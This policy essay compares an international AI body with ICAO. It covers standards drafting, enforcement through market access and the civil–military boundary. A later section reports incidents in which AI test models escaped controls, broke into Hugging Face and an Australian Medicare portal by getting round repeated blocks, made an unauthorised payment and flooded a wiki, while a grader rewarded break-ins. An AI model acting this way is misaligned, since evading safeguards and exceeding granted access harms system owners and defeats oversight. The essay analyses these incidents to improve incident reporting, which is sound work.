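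Rules about process are easier to write. A standard can require a company to look for bias in its data and record what it did. But Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee writing AI standards, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that this approach tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work, warned that a company could complete every required step and still cause harm.

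General rules also need more skilled regulators. A small country can check whether a developer crossed a computing threshold, but may have nobody able to judge a 300-page safety case. ICAO's rules on pilot fatigue suggest a solution. Every state must set fixed limits on flying hours, but may also let an airline manage fatigue by its own methods if the state's regulator is able to approve them. For AI, a country without specialists could admit only models that a trusted institute elsewhere had cleared, while countries with more expertise could assess safety cases themselves.

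### When companies write the details

Most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, identified 143 people who said online that they belonged to the committee writing the European AI standards. Of these, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent for civil society groups. One anonymous expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries made much the same point and turned out to have the same manager.

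The Commission, by contrast, told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that, in a survey of the committee's working groups, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. Neither figure is very reliable. The campaigners could count only people who advertised their membership, and the Commission's "independent" experts may include consultants with corporate clients. The standards bodies do not publish a list that would settle the question, and the Commission says it has no record of the experts' employers.

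Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions but cannot give them orders. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect until it approves them, that anyone can comment during a public consultation, and that releasing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also defended industry's central role, arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

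The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In April, she pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the EU's top court had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and had meaningfully reviewed their work before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

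The finding partly supports both sides. The Commission's review seems to be more than a formality. Seven officials follow the committee's work, and in February 2025 the Commission examined every draft and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. It also judged the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, because the two use different concepts of risk. But a review at the end can't show which options the drafters rejected early on, or whose employer benefited. According to Shrishak, drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company with an existing internal policy can set the terms.

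More money for other participants would help. The Commission gives the European consumer group on standards an average of €1.37 million a year, but that has to cover every kind of product. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want a second track in which the Commission writes common specifications through an open public process. Officials would then have an alternative if a private draft was late or too lenient. But the Commission would need to find its own technical experts, and it said in February that it had no plans at that stage to write such specifications for AI.

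An international body could have its standard cite either a particular edition of the companies' Appia specification or whichever edition is latest. If it cited a particular edition, governments would know exactly what they had accepted, but the text would become outdated. Citing the latest edition would keep the standard current, but Appia's members could then change governments' obligations without asking them. Naming the edition and voting quickly on each new one seems safer, though the vote would achieve little unless some governments had experts who could spot what had changed.

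## Whether market access could enforce AI rules

Even a well-written AI standard would achieve little if developers could ignore it without consequences. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but most governments take its standards seriously because their airlines want to fly abroad. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would similarly rely on the desire for access to foreign markets. But aviation's penalties may not work for AI, because models don't cross borders the way aircraft do.

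### How aviation rules get their force

Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. An airline therefore needs permission from each country to which it runs a scheduled service.

Article 33 requires those countries to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other states issue, provided that the rules behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention (quoted in Sofema Aviation Services, 2026). A state whose rules fall below ICAO's minimum loses the right to have its certificates and licences recognised.

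ICAO's audits help other governments find out when this has happened. The auditors examine a state's regulatory system, including its aviation laws, licensing and how it resolves safety problems, and ICAO publishes the results. According to Trager and colleagues, ICAO can also demand information from a state. Its most serious finding, a "Significant Safety Concern", means the state may be unable to properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services.

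National governments impose the penalties. The FAA rates every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. It puts countries whose regulators meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. A country can pass without copying American law, because the FAA applies ICAO's minimum standards rather than its own regulations.

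Since 2006, the EU has published a list of airlines banned from its airspace. The list can include a single airline or every airline from a country whose regulator the EU does not trust. Under its aviation law, China accepts foreign certificates and licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

One government's decision can also influence others. In 2015, a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert after taking off from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, and Britain stopped all flights to and from that airport. Trager and colleagues note that other governments may consider a decision like this when making their own, while ICAO investigates and suggests improvements.

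### What happened to Mexico

FAA inspectors reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021. The FAA moved the country to Category 2 on 25 May 2021, which froze Mexican airlines' services to the United States at their existing level (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021).

The freeze affected each of the main airlines differently:

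- **Aeromexico** lost part of its partnership with Delta, which had to take its flight codes off Aeromexico's flights, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021). Aeromexico also received 40 new aircraft that it could not use on American routes, so it flew older and more expensive ones.
- **Viva Aerobus** suspended the launch of seven routes, as AirInsight reported.
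- **Volaris** had to delay a route from Mexico City's new airport to Los Angeles. It found a partial way round the freeze by putting larger aircraft on existing routes. Cranky Flier's *The Handcuffs Are Off, Mexican Airlines Can Grow Again* says that its average flight grew from about 175 seats before the pandemic to more than 200.

Some smaller companies fared worse. NBAA (2021), the American business aviation association, warned that Mexican charter operators without a particular US certificate could not fly to the United States at all.

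Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32 percent before the downgrade to about 27 percent in the first half of 2023, according to Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). Diana Olivares, who led Mexico's air transport chamber, told Skift (2023) that the downgrade had cost the country's airlines more than $1 billion. The airlines clearly lost business, but her figure is uncertain because she spoke for the industry that wanted the rating back and the pandemic had disrupted air travel in the same period.

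The penalty worked, but slowly. The Mexican government hoped to regain Category 1 by the end of 2022, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)). After an earlier downgrade, around 2010, Mexico had needed only about four months. The same penalty can evidently produce very different results, depending on how much the regulator has to fix and how hard its government tries.

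Enforcement also did little harm to the United States. Delta lost some joint sales, but US airlines could add flights while their Mexican competitors could not. This makes the threat more believable, because a government will keep up a penalty longer if its own companies gain from it. That gain also gives other countries a reason to suspect protectionism.

The United States uses access to its aviation market for commercial ends. In July 2025, in a dispute about competition rather than safety, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) objected to Mexican policies that had forced American cargo airlines out of Mexico City's main airport, and said that the continuing joint venture between Delta and Aeromexico added to the economic harm. An AI regime would also be suspected of serving commercial ends if the countries issuing the certificates were home to the leading developers.

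### An aircraft has to land somewhere

All these penalties depend on aircraft having to land. When one does, officials know which airline operates it and where it is registered, and they can keep it on the ground. Ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short of international maritime standards.

AI models do not have to pass through a checkpoint like an airport. Trager and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and expected that governments would have to develop their export controls further to address it.

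Suppose Canada belongs to the IAIO and has banned AI from uncertified countries. A developer in one of those countries has a capable model that no outsider has tested. Canada could stop payments to the developer, forbid cloud companies from hosting the model, join other members in withholding chips, or penalise Canadians who use the model. How well each measure works depends on how the developer distributes the model.

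### Selling access online

In the simplest case, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and charges customers to send it requests. The Chinese company Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave the price as $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, half what Claude Opus 5.5 cost.

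Stopping payments would hurt this developer, because a business that sends millions of requests needs an ordinary way to pay for them. Penalising users would also deter businesses from using the service. An auditor could find it in a hospital's accounts, for example, and few hospitals would risk a fine to save money on software.

A hosting ban would work only if the developer rented servers in a member country. Withholding chips would work slowly, by limiting how many customers the developer could serve. None of these measures would stop a determined person from disguising their location and paying a reseller abroad, and the people who did so might include those Canada was most worried about.

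This case is still the closest to aviation, because the developer has to keep serving its customers and Canada can interrupt the service at any time. Canada could copy the FAA's treatment of Mexico by letting existing customers keep the current version while banning new versions. Mexican airlines survived such a freeze for more than two years, but an AI developer would probably be hurt by one within months, as its rivals released better models.

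Canada would lose more from enforcement than the United States did. Its own AI companies might welcome the ban, but every other business would lose a cheap supplier.

### Licensing the model to foreign companies

The developer could instead license a copy of the model to a foreign company, which would run it and build products on it. If that company is Canadian, the Canadian government has jurisdiction over it and can block the licence fees, order the company's cloud provider to remove the model, or take the company to court. It could also make the company pay for the missing safety tests. Withholding chips from the developer would do little, since the licensee runs the model on its own or rented machines.

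The main difficulty is knowing which model a product uses. A licensee in another uncertified country could sell finished software to Canadians without mentioning the model, or could adapt and rename the model.

Forestry has a similar problem, because nobody can tell by looking whether a plank came from a well-managed forest. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles the wood, so there is a record from the forest to the shop. Trager and colleagues noted that this kind of auditing, known as *chain of custody*, is useful when certified and uncertified goods look alike. They also noted that there are ways to mark digital files and detect tampering.

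A similar record could track a model from its developer to the software a Canadian bank buys. It would be much less useful for enforcing the IAIO's ban on goods designed with uncertified AI, because a finished car, for example, doesn't show which AI model its engineers consulted.

### Publishing the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them for free, so there is no payment to block. Withholding chips might hinder the developer's next model but would not affect copies of the published one.

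Hosting still offers some control over open-weight models, because the best ones are very large. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as 90 ordinary laptops combined. Most people who want to use it will therefore pay a hosting company to run it.

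Some of these companies are big enough for a regulator to find easily. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI had handled for its developer customers at the end of March. Canada could order hosts in its territory to refuse uncertified models, and other members could do the same.

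But a host in a non-member country could still offer the model, and a well-funded criminal group or a foreign army could buy its own servers. The model's size also protects people only for a while, because the cost of running a given capability falls quickly. Penalties for users would keep the model out of Canadian banks and hospitals, as in the other cases, but would hardly deter someone already planning a serious crime.

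| Lever | Access sold online | Licence to a foreign company | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Works against most businesses | Works if the licensee is in a member country | Fails |
| Cloud hosting | Works only if the developer rents servers in a member country | Works in member countries | Works for large models in member countries |
| Chips | Slow | Weak | Affects only the next model |
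| Liability of users | Works against businesses | Works if the model can be identified | Works against businesses, not criminals |

Members would have more influence before the developer released the weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it released the weights on 4 November. A developer with paying customers in Canada, Japan and Brazil might agree to outside tests before release if those countries threatened to block its paid service. But 12 days is very little time to notice a new model, test it and agree on a threat, and a developer that sold nothing abroad could ignore the threat.

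### How much time a ban would buy

Blocking a dangerous model is less useful if people can soon download another that is just as capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how soon that might be, using an index that combines scores from several tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier, so open models were about three months behind.

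The gap changes from day to day. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and then grew because no better open model had appeared. Other major open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind at release. A Mozilla report put the gap for Chinese models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

These are estimates of general ability, and open models could be further behind or closer on a specific task such as designing a pathogen. Among closed models, Raschka counted only those the public could use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so a government with access to those models would have more warning.

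Even so, three months is short compared with anything in ICAO's record. If the IAIO decided in March that a closed model from an uncertified country was too dangerous to import, an open model of similar ability might be available in June. The FAA's pressure on Mexico lasted 28 months, about nine times as long. Pressure through market access might lead a government to improve its regulator over several years, as it did in Mexico, but it could not contain a particular capability for that long.

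Some of the best open-weight models come from outside China. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. If the United States joined the IAIO, the US regulator could require tests before Amazon published a model, without needing a trade ban. Conditional market access is therefore most useful for persuading governments to adopt such a rule at home before the weights are public.

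AI Frontiers raised a further problem with the threat to withhold chips. If open models are good enough for most business uses, crimes and core military work, governments have less reason to stockpile the most advanced chips or fear losing access to them. Existing export agreements on weapons technology include a "no undercut" rule, which stops members from selling what another member has refused to sell. A similar rule would help keep the IAIO's members united, although it would not stop smugglers.

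### Models that serve hospitals and armies

Even a perfect trade ban would affect only the AI that the rules covered. The Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft, which include aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" (Article 3, as reproduced by UNHCR). The exclusion depends on how the aircraft is used, so ICAO's standards apply to a jet carrying tourists for an airline but not to the same type of jet carrying soldiers for an air force.

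This works reasonably well because an aircraft normally does one job at a time, but an AI model can read X-rays for a hospital while helping an army find tanks in satellite photographs.

Trager and colleagues wanted to start with civilian AI partly because arms control is slow. They gave two other reasons:

- **Private companies lead the field.** In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion.
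- **Rules for civilian AI looked achievable.** The leading AI states were already discussing them at home.

They also expected civilian rules to influence military AI, because armed forces build on civilian technology and might come under pressure to meet the same standards. Inspectors could test monitoring methods on companies before adapting them for armed forces.

Their proposal defines the boundary in two slightly different ways. Its definition exempts only sensitive systems built under a state's direct authority, but elsewhere it says that the distinction depends on how people use the technology. The model that serves both the hospital and the army is civilian under the definition, since a company built it for general sale, but the army's use of it falls outside the rules if the distinction depends on use.

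The definition based on who builds the model seems safer. The developer would have to test a commercial model before release regardless of who bought it, so an army that used the model would benefit from the tests too. But if the army trained the model further on secret data, under its own control, that version would probably be exempt.

A government could use the military exemption to escape the rules by putting its leading laboratory under the defence ministry, calling the next model a military project and skipping the tests. Trager and colleagues recognised that armed forces may compete more fiercely than companies, and that countries behind the leaders may have the strongest reasons to cut corners. The exemption would then cover some of the most dangerous models.

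The Chicago Convention exempts state aircraft, such as military planes, from its rules for civil aviation, but Article 3 bars them from flying over or landing in another country without special permission. A government that called its airliners military to avoid safety rules would therefore ground its own international services unless other countries gave permission. The IAIO could similarly bar exempt AI models from sale in member countries. That would deter a company that depended on foreign customers from abusing the exemption, but not a government that wanted a model for military advantage and never planned to sell it.

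An exempt model could still endanger civilians if thieves copied it or its operators lost control of it. Under the Convention, states promise to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own exempt aircraft. An AI agreement could include a similar promise, for instance that armed forces would protect the weights of exempt models as carefully as companies had to. The promise would be weak because outsiders could not check whether armed forces kept it. Despite the promise in the Convention, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. ICAO's Assembly responded with an explicit ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, which took 14 years to come into force.

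The case for starting with civilian AI still holds despite this objection, since leaving commercial models unregulated would not make military ones any safer. But the objection does limit what other governments could learn from an IAIO certificate. Canada could learn that another country tested its companies' models properly and still know nothing about what that country's defence ministry was training. The optional register of advanced chips might help, because it could show that a country had moved many of them to exempt sites.

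### Drones and the same boundary

Small drones are already making the distinction between civil and state aircraft harder to apply. They can land without an airport, and officials often cannot tell who is flying them. Several European airports closed in the autumn of 2025 after reported drone sightings. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2025), in *Do You Know What's in Your Skies?*, wrote that most aviation and police authorities could not identify or track small drones at low altitude, and in some cases could not establish whether a drone had been there.

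Hinata-Yamaguchi pointed out that anyone from a hobbyist to an army can misuse the same civil drone. Article 3 is little help to an airport manager who does not know whether a drone near the runway belongs to a teenager or a foreign military. ICAO's international drone standards are still incomplete and mainly cover much larger drones. For the rest, ICAO has published model regulations that states can adopt, but some countries with the most ambitious drone plans, such as Vietnam and Malaysia, may lack the money and equipment to deal with dangerous drones.

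Hinata-Yamaguchi expected that police and armed forces would be overstretched, and that transport companies would have to help detect drones. Governments may need similar help from cloud companies to control open-weight models. A cloud company can see which customers are renting enough chips to run a very large model, even if it cannot always tell what they are using the model for.

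## Whether AI has the safety culture that aviation rules rely on

Audits and trade bans can only address failures that somebody has noticed. ICAO's standards draw on a steady supply of accident reports, and on pilots' and airlines' own reports of mistakes that harmed nobody. *Safety culture* is the shared habit of reporting, investigating and learning from failures, even when reporting hurts those who do it. If AI developers lack it, an international AI body would struggle to find out what its rules should cover.

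### How aviation learns from failure

In 1951, ICAO adopted Annex 13, which covers accident investigation. The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The airline's home state and the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured can each send a representative.

The investigators' only purpose is to prevent more accidents. They do not assign blame or liability, though police and courts still can in separate proceedings. Annex 13 also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, so crews have less reason to keep quiet. The investigators should finish within a year if they can, and they send recommendations to whoever could act on them. A government that receives one has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

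Most mistakes don't end in a crash, so Annex 19, on safety management, requires every state to run a compulsory system for reporting incidents and a voluntary one for hazards the first might miss. States must also protect the information people provide.

Airlines also pool data from their flights, partly because a rival's crash may frighten their own passengers. Another reason is that competitors fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a fault that causes a near-accident at one airline could cause a fatal crash at another.

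The loss of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 shows how a finding becomes a standard. The flight recorders had underwater beacons designed to transmit for at least 30 days, but searchers did not find the recorders in that time. In December 2009, while the recorders were still missing, the French investigators recommended that ICAO and EASA extend the period to 90 days and require aircraft that fly over the sea to carry an extra beacon on a lower frequency, which travels further through water. ICAO wrote both changes into its annex on aircraft operations, with a deadline of 1 January 2018.

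The investigators published their recommendation six months after the crash, and the deadline came eight years after that. In between, MH370 disappeared carrying 30-day beacons. The process was slow, but it began with a report that any government could read, and the investigators did not have to wait for Air France to disclose the problem.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

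OpenAI then set up a public page listing cases in which its models had misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

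In another case, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI's report on the incident resembles an accident report in some ways. An automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's work, had not consistently flagged the behaviour and had marked some of the answers correct. If training rewards answers obtained by breaking in, models may learn to break in more often. OpenAI said it had since improved its grading and blocked live internet access during training and evaluation. Other developers could learn from the report, but they are not obliged to reply within 90 days.

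On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for future disclosures of safety incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case, and staff can appeal to senior leaders if a manager decides against publishing it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve outside organisations, will take longer. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework.

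The disclosures are good evidence that a leading developer will publish embarrassing facts without a law requiring it. They are weaker evidence that it would have done so unprompted. Besides the Hugging Face attack, outsiders exposed an episode in which OpenAI's agents posted on other people's websites. Researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

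OpenAI also investigates itself. In July, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was reviewing the Hugging Face attack with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. After a crash, an airline would cooperate closely with the inquiry but would not run it.

### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience shows what happens when a developer has to report a failure to a foreign government. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages released to parliament.

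| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw |
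| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He said the agent had repeatedly been blocked and had found a way round the blocks (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government believed the agent had not accessed any personal information.

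OpenAI's account differs mainly in emphasis. The company acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). A spokesperson told Kobie, in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026), that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations and was helping them investigate. Services Australia had created the mailbox for security tip-offs, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email.

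OpenAI took 83 days to send that email. For up to 54 of those days it may not have known about the breach, which would be a failure of monitoring. The remaining 29 are harder to excuse because its security team had already recorded what happened. Australia then took another nine days to pass the message from a mailbox to the prime minister's office, so a faster warning from OpenAI would not have eliminated the whole delay.

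The government's response also fell short of aviation's standards. Services Australia, whose portal had failed, sat on the review taskforce. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. The government may have had security reasons for withholding them, but other countries with similar portals cannot learn much from an unpublished investigation.

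### Pauses, dismissals and a lawsuit

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed their work at some disadvantage to themselves. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

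On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay resembles an airline grounding its own fleet over a suspected defect, except that no regulator decided when it was safe to resume.

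The treatment of staff is more troubling, though the facts are disputed. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

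The three rejected that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI already had a written policy for staff who raise concerns. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, noted that OpenAI promises in the policy to acknowledge concerns within two business days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after a case closes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals without seeing the evidence. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees may be deterred from speaking to an evaluator unless they know exactly what the three did wrong.

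Competition law is a further obstacle. In September, Amodei called for a temporary pause in developing new frontier models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. The executives said the slowdown would make time for safety work. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Wheatley reported that some other AI executives worried that slowing down would entrench the leading companies.

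The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, not the sharing of failure reports. Airlines can warn each other about a faulty part without agreeing to fly less. AI companies could probably share incident reports with much less legal risk than agreeing to a pause would carry, particularly if a government agency ran the exchange.

### How aviation built its culture

Supporters of an AI standards body can reply that aviation did not begin with these habits either. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles airport when its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had a new internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach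 TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976.

Under this arrangement, a pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Britain started its own confidential reporting system in 1982, and ICAO eventually required countries to set up voluntary reporting systems.

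This history is encouraging for AI, since one country built a trusted system within 17 months of a crash. But the system depended on the FAA's power to take away pilots' licences, which made immunity valuable to them. The US has no federal law on frontier AI, so a promise of immunity would currently offer an American developer little. Pilots also share their passengers' danger, whereas an AI researcher in California risked nothing personally when an agent broke into a portal in Australia.

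### Which comes first

Annex 13 was 25 years old when NASA began collecting reports. Aviation therefore did not need a mature safety culture before it adopted international standards, and those standards probably helped to create one by making it normal to investigate without assigning blame.

In those early years, however, ICAO could learn from crashes, which airlines could not easily hide. With AI, often only the developer has the records that would reveal a failure, and sometimes it has not looked at them. An AI body could start without a strong safety culture, but it would have less to learn from than ICAO did in 1951, which is a reason to begin with rules on reporting. For example, a standard for containing AI agents would be much better if its drafters had first read a few hundred honest accounts of how agents had escaped.

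Australia's review recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent such incidents. Penalties would give developers a reason to value immunity, but the threat of prosecution could make them more guarded. Aviation addresses this by keeping safety investigations separate from criminal ones.

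### What a rule could require

A rule could define what counts as a reportable incident. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that distinguishes an *incident*, in which an AI system has caused harm, from a *hazard*, in which it plausibly could cause harm. The monitor lists an OpenAI model's deletion of users' files as an incident (OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026)) and a warning about future models' hacking skills as a hazard (OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025)).

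Near-misses fall between real harm and a general warning. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the German wiki episode didn't fit neatly into either category. Annex 13 classifies an event in which an accident nearly happened as a *serious incident*. An AI rule could similarly cover any case in which a model gained unauthorised access, whether or not it did damage. OpenAI's proposed common severity levels could then distinguish a stray post on a wiki from an attack on a hospital.

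Deadlines are also easy to write into a rule, but their effect depends on when they start. If developers had been required to notify a foreign government within 72 hours of recording a breach of its systems, Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. That would still have been eight weeks after the breach, and the 72 hours would never begin for a developer that never checked its records. The rule would also have to require developers to keep records of what agents do and search them promptly. Governments would have to name a contact who reads urgent messages at weekends.

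Protecting people who report safety problems needs more care in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake on the same approach, so removing a name usually hides who reported it. But perhaps only six people at an AI company know about a problem in a particular training run. Anonymity would not protect them, so the law would have to forbid retaliation and specify what they could disclose, and to whom. A clear right to give certain information to METR or a national AI institute might have prevented part of the dispute at OpenAI. The institutes could collect reports, as NASA does in aviation, if they had no power to punish the people who made them.

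No rule can make a manager welcome bad news, or make an engineer spend an afternoon on an odd result that is probably harmless. Rules also can't guarantee that a company under commercial pressure will be candid. Boeing, for example, didn't tell the FAA enough about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Inspectors can check that a company has a reporting channel and meets its deadlines, but they can't easily tell how many problems go unreported. A company with very few reports may be unusually safe, or its staff may not be reporting the problems they see.
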